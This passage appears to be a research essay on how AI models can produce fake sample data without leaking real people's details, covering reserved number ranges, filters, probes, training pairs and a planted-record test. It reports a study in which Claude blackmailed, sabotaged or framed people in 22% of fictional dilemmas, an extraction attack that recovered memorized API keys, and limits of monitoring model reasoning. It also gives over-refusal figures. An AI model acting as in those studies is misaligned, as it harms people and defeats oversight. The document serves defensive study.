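The more likely problem is that an invented record matches a real one by chance. According to ACMA (2026), Australia's communications regulator, 86 million of the country's 100 million mobile numbers starting with 04 are in use, some of them in cars and vending machines. About 17 of 20 random ones would be working numbers. ACMA also says the Korean series *Squid Game* showed a real phone number, whose owner got about 4,000 calls a day until the producers edited the episode.

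The best answer gives 20 complete customer records, without questions or warnings, and uses reserved values for the contact details. A regulator or standards body has set these values aside so that they belong to no one. For email, *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists example.com, example.net and example.org, along with anything ending in .example, .test or .invalid. Eastlake and Panitz were concerned about test software that "can escape" and run on the public internet, as when a test system emails its fake customers.

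Of the American phone numbers with 555 in the middle, only 555-0100 to 555-0199 are reserved for entertainment and advertising, though many people think all of them are fictional. The source for this range is *555 Line Numbers* from NANPA, the body that administers North American phone numbers. ATIS's *555 NXX Line Number Reference Document* (2017) records that administrators had given out 7,000 of the 10,000 possible 555 numbers by August 2000, mostly for information services that never started. They later took nearly all of them back, but the industry could assign them again. A model should therefore use a number like 555-0142, which is in the reserved range, instead of one like 555-7312, which is fictional only by film convention.

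The UK regulator Ofcom reserves ranges of 1,000 phone numbers each for TV and radio drama, and ACMA's *Phone numbers for use in TV shows, films and creative works* lists the Australian equivalents. The US Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* lists the number combinations that the agency never assigns.

| Field | Values that belong to no one | Set by |
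|---|---|---|
| Email or web address | example.com, example.net, example.org, or any name ending in .example, .test or .invalid | Eastlake and Panitz |
| US phone | Any area code, then 555-0100 to 555-0199 | NANPA |
| UK mobile | 07700 900000 to 900999 | Ofcom |
| London landline | 020 7946 0000 to 0999 | Ofcom |
| UK landline, no particular area | 01632 960000 to 960999 | Ofcom |
| Australian landline | Area code 02, 03, 07 or 08, then 5550 or 7010 and any four digits | ACMA |
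| Australian mobile | 30 listed numbers, such as 0491 570 006 | ACMA |
| US Social Security number | Starts with 000, 666 or 900 to 999, has 00 in the middle, or ends in 0000 | Social Security Administration |

Starting a synthetic Social Security number with 000 is safer than starting it with 900, because the US tax agency issues its own nine-digit numbers beginning with 9. The advice to use reserved values is well supported, since the organisations that issue the numbers publish the reserved ranges.

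Models already use reserved values some of the time. Both sample answers in Anthropic's guide used the phone number 1-800-555-0142, although the prompt doesn't mention reserved values. Somos, which administers US toll-free numbers, lists the 555 exchange as closed in every toll-free code, so no business can have that number. However, one answer also sent customers to Acme.com, an ordinary domain that someone can own.

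The next table compares a careless version of one customer record with a safer one. It describes the careless version's digits instead of printing them because about half of the possible numbers in that area code are in use.

| Field | Careless version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Elara Voss | Denise Hartwell |
| Email | Her name at a popular free mail service | denise.hartwell@example.com |
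| Phone | 716 and seven random digits | 716-555-0137 |
| Address | A house number on a real Buffalo street | 48 Sample Orchard Lane, Buffalo, NY 14201 |
| Employer | A plausible local plumbing firm | Example Plumbing Supply |
| Social Security number | Nine random digits | 000-52-1187 |

The safer record keeps a real city, area code and postal code, so the form can still check that they match. The invented employer has "Example" in its name because a plausible company name probably belongs to a real firm. If the form rejects a number starting with 000, the developer can switch off that check in the test system.

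No personal names are reserved for fictional use, so there may be a real Denise Hartwell, but nothing else in the record could lead to her. Repeated names are a bigger nuisance. If customer lists repeated first names as often as the stories in the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, a list of 20 customers would include about 14 pairs with the same first name. Banning the overused names didn't solve the problem, because the models began overusing other names and used fewer names that appear in official registries. It worked better to have the model propose five sets of names for each story and have software choose among them, favoring names the model had rarely used. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. For a customer list, a program can draw names from a public list.

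The model should add a sentence after the records saying that they are invented and that the phone numbers and email addresses come from reserved ranges. It shouldn't promise that no such person exists, because it can't know that. A label isn't enough by itself, since in 1977 the Social Security Administration found 12 people still using the number from Hilda Whitcher's clearly marked sample card.

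### Ten thousand rows for a load test

A developer testing how a system handles heavy use may ask for 10,000 customer records. If the model wrote the records itself, with random phone numbers in Buffalo's area code, about 4,900 of the numbers would be real, and each record would be another chance for it to recall real data. The better answer is a short program that generates the records on the developer's computer.

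Baudry and colleagues had GPT-4 write test data, programs that generate test data, and add-ons for existing faker libraries. Only 29 of the 42 programs and add-ons ran, but that was in early 2024, and models now write code far better. One add-on paired Portuguese wines with dishes and checked that white wine went with fish, so a program can keep related fields consistent.

For the load test, the important lines could look like this in Python:

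```python
area = AREA_CODES[row // 100]
phone = f"{area}-555-{row % 100 + 100:04d}"
email = f"user{row:05d}@example.com"
name = random.choice(FIRST_NAMES) + " " + random.choice(LAST_NAMES)
```

The variable `row` counts from 0 to 9,999. Each area code has only 100 reserved numbers, so the program moves to a new area code every 100 rows and needs 100 area codes to give every customer a different number. Ofcom's ranges would supply 20,000 British numbers, and ACMA's landline ranges would supply 80,000 Australian ones.

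The program picks the first name and the surname separately. With this independent sampling, a row can match a real person's record only by luck, even if every name on the lists is real. It also produces nonsense, such as a Buffalo address with a Texas postal code. The program can avoid this by drawing linked fields, such as city, state and postal code, together and everything else separately. *FAME* (2025), a dataset for testing whether models can forget information, uses a similar process to create fictional people. Their names come from the Faker library, and their phone numbers, street addresses and birth dates come from random number generators.

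A random number generator has no access to the model's training data, so the values it produces can't be recalled from that data. But this protects only the values that the program generates. If the model types 50 "sample customers" into the program for it to shuffle, some of them could be real.

The model should also mention that the rows can't show how real customers behave. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), researchers generated about a million imaginary people with six open models and simulated their answers to more than 500 questions. The more of a person's description the model had written, the more skewed the simulated opinions were. One simulation of the 2024 US presidential election predicted a Democratic sweep.

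### API keys and card numbers in a working format

An API key is a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Programmers need fake ones for sample code or to test software that looks for leaked keys.

Unlike a phone number, a key can be dangerous because the model remembers it. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), the security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million secrets, such as keys and passwords, in code that programmers published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. Models train on a lot of public code, and Zhao, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) that models can reproduce some of these keys. With one prompt, they got at least six keys from GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-27B, and each key matched one in public code on GitHub.

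Long random strings practically never match by chance, so these matches are strong evidence of memorization. They are weaker evidence of danger because the team, for ethical reasons, didn't test whether the keys worked. The owners may have cancelled them, or they may have been dummy keys that programmers copied from one another. The team was also attacking the models rather than asking them for placeholders.

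The best example key is a placeholder that the provider publishes. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, prints the access key AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE in its own instructions. If no placeholder exists, the model can write a line of code that adds random characters to the correct prefix. It should also replace any real key in code the user has pasted. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different keys that people had typed into coding chats, and some were still in use.

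Card numbers need a different solution because an invented one can match a real card. If a 16-digit number begins with a bank's eight-digit prefix and ends with a correct check digit, the seven digits left allow ten million possible numbers. If the bank has issued a million of them, one invented number in ten is someone's card. The payment company Stripe publishes test numbers, such as 4242 4242 4242 4242, which developers use with special test keys. It recommends a different test card for each independent scenario that depends on the card's state, so the model should take several from the published list instead of inventing more.

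A request for valid check digits isn't suspicious in itself. *REDACT* (2026) consists of fabricated personal details for testing software that finds personal information, and its identifiers must pass the usual checks because the software would otherwise ignore them. Its planned terms of use forbid impersonating people or generating credentials.

If a user asks for keys or cards that actually work, the model should decline that part of the request and point to the provider's test system. A tester needs only the right format, and only someone who wants access or money needs a live value. Stripe's *Test your integration* describes up to five separate test environments, called sandboxes, where no money moves.

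### Patient notes like those of a named clinic

The model has probably never seen the clinic's notes, so it will most likely invent them, although you can't confirm they're invented from how realistic they look. Even an invented note could end up in a fraudulent insurance claim under the clinic's name or make the clinic look incompetent.

The model should therefore write the notes for an invented clinic with the same specialty, size and region. It can ask which features of the real notes matter, such as the layout, the abbreviations or the mix of illnesses. These notes are enough for training staff or testing software. The model should say that it hasn't tried to reproduce the real clinic's patients. A researcher who needs the real statistical patterns has to work with the clinic.

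The experiments give some support for changing the clinic's name, because models recall more when the prompt contains more of the original context. But no published test appears to have checked whether removing a clinic's name reduces recall. The main reason to change the name is that a note from a fictional clinic can't mislead anyone about a real one.

### A sample file on a named private person

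Suppose a user asks for a sample personnel file on a particular woman who isn't famous. Each detail in the file could hurt her, whether the model recalled, guessed or invented it. A recalled home address exposes her, and so does a correct guess about her sexual orientation, which GPT-4o often made in Staufer and Morehouse's test. An invented disciplinary record could damage her reputation, because a reader has no way to tell which details are true.

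Models have long recognized direct versions of this request. *XSTest* (2023), a test for exaggerated caution, includes 25 prompts about privacy that a model should refuse, such as a question about a Tinder match's date of birth. GPT-4 fully refused 92% of them and partly refused the rest. A request for a "sample file" on the same person asks for similar information but looks like ordinary office work.

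The best answer is the same file for an invented employee, or an empty template with the real employee's name at the top. A manager preparing her real file can fill in the template, and so can the employee herself if she is the one asking. This advice is based on reasoning, since nobody seems to have measured how often models put true details in files labeled as samples.

A model should have more latitude with fiction about public figures, because satire and historical novels depend on putting invented words in real people's mouths. It should be willing, for example, to write a president's imaginary letter complaining about the plumbing. Fictional characters are safer, and Baudry and colleagues note that names from *Star Trek* or *Seinfeld* make more entertaining test data than John Doe. The model should hold back when asked for a realistic private document, such as a living politician's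 hospital record, because a copy without its context could be mistaken for a leak. A novelist can usually describe the diagnosis without a replica of the record.

### More rows like 30 real ones

Here the real data is in the prompt, so the model may copy it, as Ward and colleagues found with digits. The user is probably doing legitimate work and already has the data, but may share the new rows as fake data even if some are copied.

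The model should treat the 30 rows as a description of the format and write a program, as for the load test. The program should take names, phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers from name lists, random generators and reserved ranges, never from the pasted rows. Shuffling the real values isn't enough, because a shuffled phone number still belongs to a customer. The program can draw ordinary categories, such as the type of subscription, in the proportions found in the rows, but it should merge any category that only one customer has with others. If only one of the 30 lives in Alaska, a row from Alaska points to that person. The program can also keep a broad relationship, such as higher spending among premium customers, without copying anyone's exact spending.

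Unlike in the other requests, the real records are available for comparison here. A script can quickly compare all 900 pairs of old and new rows and flag any shared identifier or long run of digits. It should compare the rows as text, as LevAtt does. The experiments on tables give good support for checking for copying, although they didn't test this recipe. The model should still tell the user to treat the new rows as confidential if the originals were, because 30 rows are too few to hide any one customer's influence on the proportions.

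### Sample entries from a confidential file

An employee wants to show a supplier "a few sample entries" from a customer file that the company has connected to its assistant and marked confidential. The model should decline to share entries from the file and offer invented ones based on the employee's description. It shouldn't just change a few details in real entries, because personal details can survive rewriting, as they did in Gemini's job postings. It also shouldn't copy the file's column headings, since a heading such as "reason for debt collection" can reveal something the company wants to keep private. It should tell the employee that it can't share the file's contents and that the sample customers are made up.

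If the employee's role clearly gives them access to the file, the company should say so in its instructions. The model shouldn't infer permission from a confident tone.

### Which features should change the answer

A real name in the request can make the model more likely to reproduce memorized text, and false records under that name can hurt someone. If the request names an organisation, replacing it with an invented one is usually enough. For a private person, the model should leave out facts about them.

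A fragment of a real document in a request deserves more attention than a name because it can prompt a model to recite the rest. This risk is the best-supported reason for a model to change its answer. A model given the first half of a patient's note should copy its layout but write about a fictional patient.

A demand for live values should always change the answer, as with the API keys, because it removes the innocent explanation. Insistence on one rare combination of attributes should also change it. Suppose someone wants a sample patient who is a 34-year-old female firefighter with a disease that affects one person in 50,000. If one person in 70 is that age, half are women, one in 2,000 is a firefighter, and the four attributes are independent, the chance that a given person has all of them is 1 in 14 billion. A region of 3 million people would almost certainly contain no such patient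 by chance.

When the requested combination of details is rare, a truly invented patient is harmless, but a user with a particular reason for choosing that combination may have met a real patient who fits it. The model can offer a different patient, such as a 41-year-old paramedic with a similar disease. A teacher will probably accept, whereas someone seeking facts about a neighbor will probably insist on the original. This test can be wrong, because some users have good reasons to insist, such as a nurse writing about a published case.

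The words "patient", "passport" and "realistic" shouldn't change the answer, because they all belong in ordinary requests. Baudry and colleagues, for example, describe test data as "realistic, but not real". *XSTest* checks whether models are misled by wording, by pairing dangerous prompts with harmless ones that use similar words. *CourtGuard* (2026), which uses those prompts to evaluate automated judges, gives the example of "kill a process", a routine computer command. Its analysis of disagreements identifies the boundary between public and private facts as one source of judges' errors.

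### Three views on how cautious to be

One view is that a model should comply unless harm is evident. Developers routinely need test data, plain requests for it rarely reproduce a memorized record, and a refusal may lead a developer to test with real customers' records instead. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This doesn't prove causation, but a developer who trains a model to be warier about records should expect some extra refusals of harmless requests.

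Those refusals are much more common on some tests than on others. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in *XSTest*, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. These prompts cover many subjects, so the rate for sample records could be quite different.

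The stricter view is that a model should decline anything tied to a real source. The model can't reliably tell when it is reciting, the patient in a leaked note has much more to lose than the user, and the user can ask again without naming the clinic. It is also harder to talk a model out of a firm rule than out of a judgment. But many harmless requests name real companies or people, such as a request for sample data in the layout of a well-known company's export file or for a comic sketch about a prime minister. The rule also misses dangerous requests that name no source, such as one for a working-format key.

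Others would leave the matter to filters and differentially private training. A filter treats every user alike, can search for exact strings that a model might not recognize as real, and doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Filtering is a good idea for keys, which have distinctive formats. Differential privacy, however, doesn't prevent chance matches or protect records in a prompt. Filters also block harmless requests. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the software around Anthropic's Opus 5 blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so the software caused nearly three-quarters of the unnecessary refusals.

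| Request | Comply unless harm is evident | Decline if tied to a real source | Rely on filters and private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers | Works if the values are reserved | Works if the values are reserved | Doesn't stop chance matches |
| 10,000 rows | Works if a program generates them | Works if a program generates them | Thousands of chance matches |
| Keys and cards | May return a memorized key | May return a memorized key | Catches keys, but may block placeholders |
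| Named clinic | False notes under a real name | Refuses a job that is safe with an invented clinic | Misses false notes |
| Named private person | Risky, because the request looks routine | Protects the person | Misses invented accusations |
| 30 pasted rows | May return real rows as fake ones | Refuses ordinary work | Catches copies only if it compares them with the prompt |
| Confidential file | May hand over real customers | Protects the file | Misses paraphrased entries |

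Complying is the right starting point, since it suits the most common requests and the other two approaches would refuse or block a lot of harmless work. Its weakness is that it relies on harm being evident, and in the last three rows the harm is hard to see because a leaked record looks just like an invented one. The model therefore needs habits that work even when it can't spot the leak. It should use reserved values and programs by default, move records away from real organisations, and refuse only live credentials, facts about private people and the contents of confidential files. A filter for keys is a useful backup if it lets the published placeholders through.

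## Training and testing the judgment

When a model writes a phone number into a sample customer record, nothing labels the number as remembered or invented. A developer therefore can't simply train the model to withhold only the details it remembers. The developer can try to detect recall with separate software, or train habits that are safe whether the details are remembered or invented.

### Looking for recall inside the model

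Recall and invention are hard to separate even with full access to a model's internals. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the one below. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), drawing on the work of Huang and colleagues, explains that certain tokens in the opening text trigger the lower layers to encode a few influential tokens of the memorized continuation. The model then fills the gaps with its general ability to write, so a recited patient note would be partly remembered and partly composed.

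Researchers can still look for statistical traces of memorization with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a text and predicts whether the model memorized it. The probe in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) had an AUC of 0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.93 on Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe can also recognize memorized sequences that were not among its training examples. This worked in every model the researchers tried, from 70 million to 7.24 billion parameters, but they used only seven sequences for four of the models, and their most thoroughly checked set had 30.

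Even the better of these AUC scores, 0.93, would mean many false alarms. A probe with that score could flag 85% of memorized records and 15% of invented ones. If a chatbot wrote 100,000 sample records and 100 of them were memorized, the probe would flag 85 of those and about 15,000 invented records, so only about one flagged record in 180 would be memorized. The 15 memorized records it missed would be a bigger problem than the false alarms, because the software can replace a flagged record by having the model write another.

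It is also unclear whether a probe would work on a phone number. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* cautions that its probe's stability doesn't show that the probe transfers to other domains.

A simpler idea is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is remembering a real person, but this may not keep working. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Recalling a phone number takes no reasoning, so a model could probably do it without leaving any sign in the text. No published experiment appears to have asked a model, record by record, which of its sample customers it remembered.

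### Comparing the output with the training data

A developer who has the training data can check each answer against it before the user sees it. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) describes such a check, which Yang and colleagues designed for models that write code. Software moves a window along the generated code and counts the stretches that also appear in the training data, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. An output filter makes the same comparison but blocks or rewrites the answer when it finds a match. Without the training data, Yang and colleagues use estimates instead, such as the perplexity and zlib measures that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2.

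The window length is a compromise, as it was in the search by Aerni and colleagues, because a long window misses contact details and a short one blocks ordinary phrases such as "thank you for your order".

Near copies of any length can get past a filter that blocks only exact matches. Suppose a filter blocks any 20 consecutive words from the training data, and a model repeats a 60-word patient note with every fifteenth word changed. The longest unchanged run is 14 words, so the filter lets the note through, although 56 of the words come from the patient's file.

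*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts a near copy as part of the training data if it falls within a chosen tolerance of a training passage, using a chosen measure of difference. A filter could use the same rule for patient notes, but it would block too many phone numbers. With a tolerance of one digit, it would block 91 numbers to protect one, because each ten-digit number has 90 others that differ from it in one digit. A better filter would extract the identifiers, remove spaces and punctuation, and compare them exactly, keeping the tolerant comparison for free text.

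Even a tolerant filter compares wording, so it can miss a real fact that the model has rephrased. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying memorization, distinguishes verbatim memorization from factual memorization, in which a model repeats a fact from its training data in completely different words. Models very often learn facts without memorizing the exact text of any document that contains them. A generated note saying that the only midwife in a small town is in treatment for alcoholism exposes her however the model phrases it.

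A filter can also reveal the data it protects. If a chatbot will repeat any phone number a user types except those in its training data, the user can find those numbers by trial and error.

### Training on pairs of requests

A developer can teach a model habits that don't depend on where a value came from, instead of trying to detect recall. The right answers to the seven example requests, from 20 fake customers to a confidential file, depended on a few features, such as a real person's name or a demand for working credentials. The model has to respond to those features and ignore others, which a developer can teach with pairs of requests that differ in only one feature.

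| Request | Changed version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fake patients for a scheduling app | 20 realistic fake patients for a scheduling app | No |
| Three sample invoices for a bakery | Three sample invoices for a bakery in Leeds | No |
| A sample discharge note from a heart clinic | A sample discharge note from a named heart clinic | Yes, by moving the note to an invented clinic |
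| Sample rows, given the column names | Sample rows, given the column names and three real rows | Yes, by generating new values without reusing the real ones |
| Ten test card numbers | Ten test card numbers that will go through | Yes, by offering the payment company's test cards and declining the rest |

If every change led to a more cautious answer, the model might learn that any extra detail is a warning. The pairs in the first two rows prevent this, so a developer should include plenty of them.

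Grading several possible answers to each request teaches more than marking one answer right or wrong. For the request that names a real clinic, a grader could give full marks to a complete note that uses an invented clinic and reserved contact details, along with a sentence explaining the change. The same note with random phone numbers would score slightly lower. A refusal would score low, and a convincing note under the real clinic's name would score lower still. For the request for 20 fake patients, a refusal would score near the bottom because nothing in the request justifies it.

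Software can do some of the grading by checking whether each phone number and email address comes from a reserved range, which doesn't require access to the training data. This makes reserved values useful in training, because they get a high score whether or not the model could have recalled a real value. People or other models have to judge the rest, such as whether a note identifies a real person. An AI grader judges privacy more reliably when it has people's ratings of other answers to the same request, with their explanations.

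A grader should be careful about rewarding reassurances such as "none of these people exist," because the model will learn to add them whether or not they are true. A statement that the phone numbers come from a reserved range is just as useful to the developer, and software can check it.

No one appears to have published work on training a model with such pairs for sample-data requests, so the evidence on whether this would work comes from other kinds of training.

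### Whether the training would carry over

The most relevant experiments are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases on average. They then wrote thousands of similar dilemmas, collected responses in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on them.

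| Training data | Approximate size | Bad behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About the same improvement |

Training on good behavior alone helped surprisingly little, and adding the reasons for that behavior helped much more. But training on scenarios this close to the test did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

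In the advice data, a user has the dilemma and the AI only talks it through, so the training looked quite unlike the test. The model trained on this data also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The quality of the data mattered a lot. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, and without that step, the rate of bad behavior in the test was 19%.

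For sample data, this suggests that each training answer should explain its choice, for example by saying that a random phone number may belong to a stranger who will get the test messages. It also suggests including conversations about the problem itself, such as a manager asking how to give a supplier a demonstration without exposing customers' data.

The comparison has limits, since inventing a customer is much less serious than blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for some narrow problems, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak. Using a reserved phone number is a similarly narrow habit, so direct training would probably be enough. Recognizing that an unusual sample patient might be the user's neighbor takes broader judgment, and a model could easily learn the training examples without learning the principle.

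Explaining the principles to a model before training the behavior may help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, before the usual training on conversations. Two models given the same conversation training could adopt different values, depending on which rules their documents discussed. A developer could try training a model on documents about why invented records can harm real people, then on the paired requests.

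Lindsey is more pessimistic about training in general. In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published the results on the advice data, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The success of one carefully made dataset evidently did not settle whether alignment training generalizes well.

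In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose and test ways of training small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including revealing or acting on personal information inappropriately. For all ten, the agents' top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times the size. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

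This is encouraging for privacy training, though it concerns models much smaller than commercial chatbots. It also suggests that a developer who trains only on customer tables shouldn't expect better patient notes. The training requests should include tables, letters, notes and code, with one format held back for testing.

Later training can undo the gains. For instance, fine-tuning a model on empathetic conversations can lead it to bring up private details it would previously have withheld. A developer would need to repeat the tests after every round of training, as with tests for memorized email addresses.

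### Invented records as training material

Training on good answers takes many good sample records, which shouldn't contain real people's data. The largest collection of invented private documents is *Privasis*, with 1,414,871 records and about 55 million labeled details, or 39 per record. Health is the biggest category at 20.7%, and others include court papers, job applications and family messages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated about two-thirds of the records.

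For each record, the researchers first gave a model an invented profile and had it propose a type of document and some background. The model then wrote a draft and revised it up to three times. A second model compared each revision with the previous version for specificity and realism. Revision tended to make all the records alike, so the software also scored how much each new version added to the variety of the collection. It accepted a revision if

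α × (judge's preference) + β × (change in variety) > 0.5

where α and β are weights that set the importance of each part.

Seven people judged a mix of these records and documents written by humans, without knowing which were which. They found 113 of 128 invented records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 real ones. The team also used the records to train a 4-billion-parameter model to remove chosen details from a document. It fully succeeded on 72.5% of an ordinary set of tests, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 70.3%.

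The team checked whether any of the invented people were real. It first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's research tool 100 full profiles, including name, age, sex, citizenship, email and phone number, and asked it to find each person. Five searches went off topic. In 15 cases the tool found several possible people, with exactly the same name in eight cases and similar names in seven, but their other details didn't fit. In three cases it returned an exact match, but the researchers checked and found large discrepancies in age and contact details. The tool labeled the rest as fabricated. The team then ran 1,000 profiles through GPT-5 with web search, which identified none as real.

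Finding no real people in 1,000 profiles is good evidence that the models were not reciting well-known people's records, but it is weaker evidence about the whole collection. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 4,200 people among 1.4 million profiles. Web search also can't find someone whose details were in a private file or on a page that has since gone offline.

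The check also looked for profiles that matched a whole person, so a profile could pass even if its phone number belonged to a stranger with a different name and age. A model trained on the collection could then learn that number and repeat it as sample data. Because the details are labeled, a program could easily replace each phone number and email address with a reserved one before training.

### What privacy benchmarks measure

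According to Anthropic's summary of the work on automated researchers, the agents used the privacy benchmarks ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens. All three are based on contextual integrity, a principle that OpenAI's rules now also include. They typically test whether a model that knows one person's secret will reveal it to someone else.

Models have not always done well on such questions. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that GPT-4 revealed secrets 22% of the time. In half of those cases it acknowledged that the information was private and revealed it anyway. In 38% it lost track of who knew what, such as by writing "As you know" to someone who didn't know. The speaker also showed that scores on ConfAIde had stayed "basically flat" while coding and mathematics scores rose quickly. GPT-4 is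 now an old model, and the gains that Chen and colleagues' agents made suggest that direct training can improve this skill even though general progress did not.

Other tests involve agents, which handle files and send messages. Singapore AISI (2026), a government AI safety institute, worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. Agents had struggled to avoid this in an earlier international exercise. Possible causes include misjudging the data's sensitivity or audience and making things up. The institute adds that automated and human graders may disagree about what counts as a failure.

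None of these benchmarks appears to include a request for sample data. They mostly give the model private information in a story, a file or an email, and test whether the model passes it on. This is close to the case of the employee who wants sample entries from a confidential file. When a developer asks for 20 fake customers, the conversation contains nothing private, so any real record would have to come from the model's weights. The benchmarks don't test for this, so a perfect score on them would not rule out the model giving the developer a real person's phone number.

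### A test that asks for sample data

To test for leaks from the weights, a researcher needs to know what is in the training data and be able to recognize it. The researcher can plant invented records in the training data of a small open model and hold back similar ones for comparison, the same control that Amin and colleagues used to audit synthetic datasets.

The researcher invents 1,000 customers for a fictional Australian shop. Each has a name, an email address and a unique phone number in the reserved Australian range 02 5550 0000 to 02 5550 9999. A program then picks 500 of the customers at random, adds their details to the training data in ordinary-looking order confirmations, and leaves out the other 500.

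Each planted customer should appear perhaps 20 times, because with single copies the test might find nothing even in a model that leaks.

After training, the researcher asks the model for sample data in the words a developer would use. Some requests name only the fields, others name the invented shop, and a few include the opening of one of its order emails. The researcher should write them all in advance, because a search for a prompt that produces a particular text can succeed even when the text was not in the training data. Earlier researchers had searched for a prompt that would make a model produce a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took success as a sign of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows that the same kind of search also produced a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, made long after the model's training data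 ended.

The researcher then counts the customers in each group whose phone numbers appear in the output, counting each customer once. Suppose the result is 30 planted customers and 12 held-out ones.

The 12 are not surprising. A model might have learned only that this shop's customers have numbers starting with 02 5550. Each number it makes up in that range has a 500 in 10,000 chance, or 5%, of belonging to a held-out customer, so 240 different invented numbers would produce about 12 matches. They would also produce about 12 matches with planted customers. The excess is

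30 − 12 = 18

so the model probably recalled about 18 of the 500 planted customers, or 3.6%.

To see whether luck could explain the excess, suppose the model had learned nothing about individual customers. Each of the 42 matches would then be equally likely to come from either group, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 30 or more from the planted group is

P = [C(42, 30) + C(42, 31) + … + C(42, 42)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.004

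where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k matches out of 42. Luck would produce a result this lopsided about once in 250 tests. With 42 matches, a split of 27 to 15 would have been just enough to get below the usual 5% threshold.

*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) planted 40 artificial items in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that the verdict on whether it had memorized them changed with the measure. One measure is the average probability the model gives to a planted text, and another is whether the model writes out the secret. For sample data, matches in the output are the better choice because they are what a developer would receive. The researcher still has to choose a measure before looking at the results.

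The 3.6% isn't an estimate for commercial chatbots, which are much larger and are trained on most people's details fewer than 20 times. The test is more useful for comparing two versions of the same small model, one with the paired training and one without. Because results vary between training runs, the researcher should train each version several times.

### Why the test needs three scores

A model that refuses every request would produce no matches in either group, so its excess would be zero. It would therefore score as the safest possible model, although it would be useless.

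The second score therefore measures over-refusal. The researcher sends 200 harmless schema-only requests and counts how many the model fails to fulfill. Incomplete answers should count as failures too, or a model could pass by repeating one customer record 20 times.

The third score covers chance matches. A model that invents phone numbers at random in Buffalo's area code would show no excess, but about half of its numbers would be real. So the researcher sets aside the generated contact details that fall in reserved ranges and looks up the rest in public registries. Domain records show whether an email address uses a real domain, company registers whether a business exists, and numbering records whether a phone company holds the block a phone number belongs to. Nobody should call or text the numbers to check them.

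The table shows how three models might score. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Model | Planted matches | Held-out matches | Excess | Harmless requests refused | Contact details found in real registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before paired training | 30 | 12 | 18 | 2% | 45% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | None |
| After paired training | 14 | 13 | 1 | 3% | 1% |

The model that refuses everything beats the trained one on the first and third scores, because it writes no records that could match a real person. Only the second score penalizes it for refusing.

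The researcher also needs a rule for combining the scores. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each benchmark closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then take the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a model gets zero overall if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. The model that refuses everything would get zero, but so would a model that stopped leaking and kept its refusals at exactly 2%, since it closed none of the gap on refusals.

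Their rule for general ability fits refusals better. They disqualify a model if the 95% confidence interval for its score falls entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 requests, a model that went from 4 refusals to 20 would fail this check, but one that went from 4 to 12 would pass. A developer who wants to catch the smaller increase needs to send more than 200 requests.

A model can also do well by learning the particular test. If the paired training consists mostly of customer tables, good results on customer tables are weak evidence of how the model will handle patient notes, as the direct training in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments showed. A second version of the test should therefore plant invented patient notes and ask for sample notes, using a format that the paired training never included. Matching phone numbers wouldn't be enough to detect copied notes, so each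 planted note would need an unusual combination of facts, such as a beekeeper who is allergic to penicillin and broke a wrist on a ferry, and a grader would have to look for those facts in any wording.
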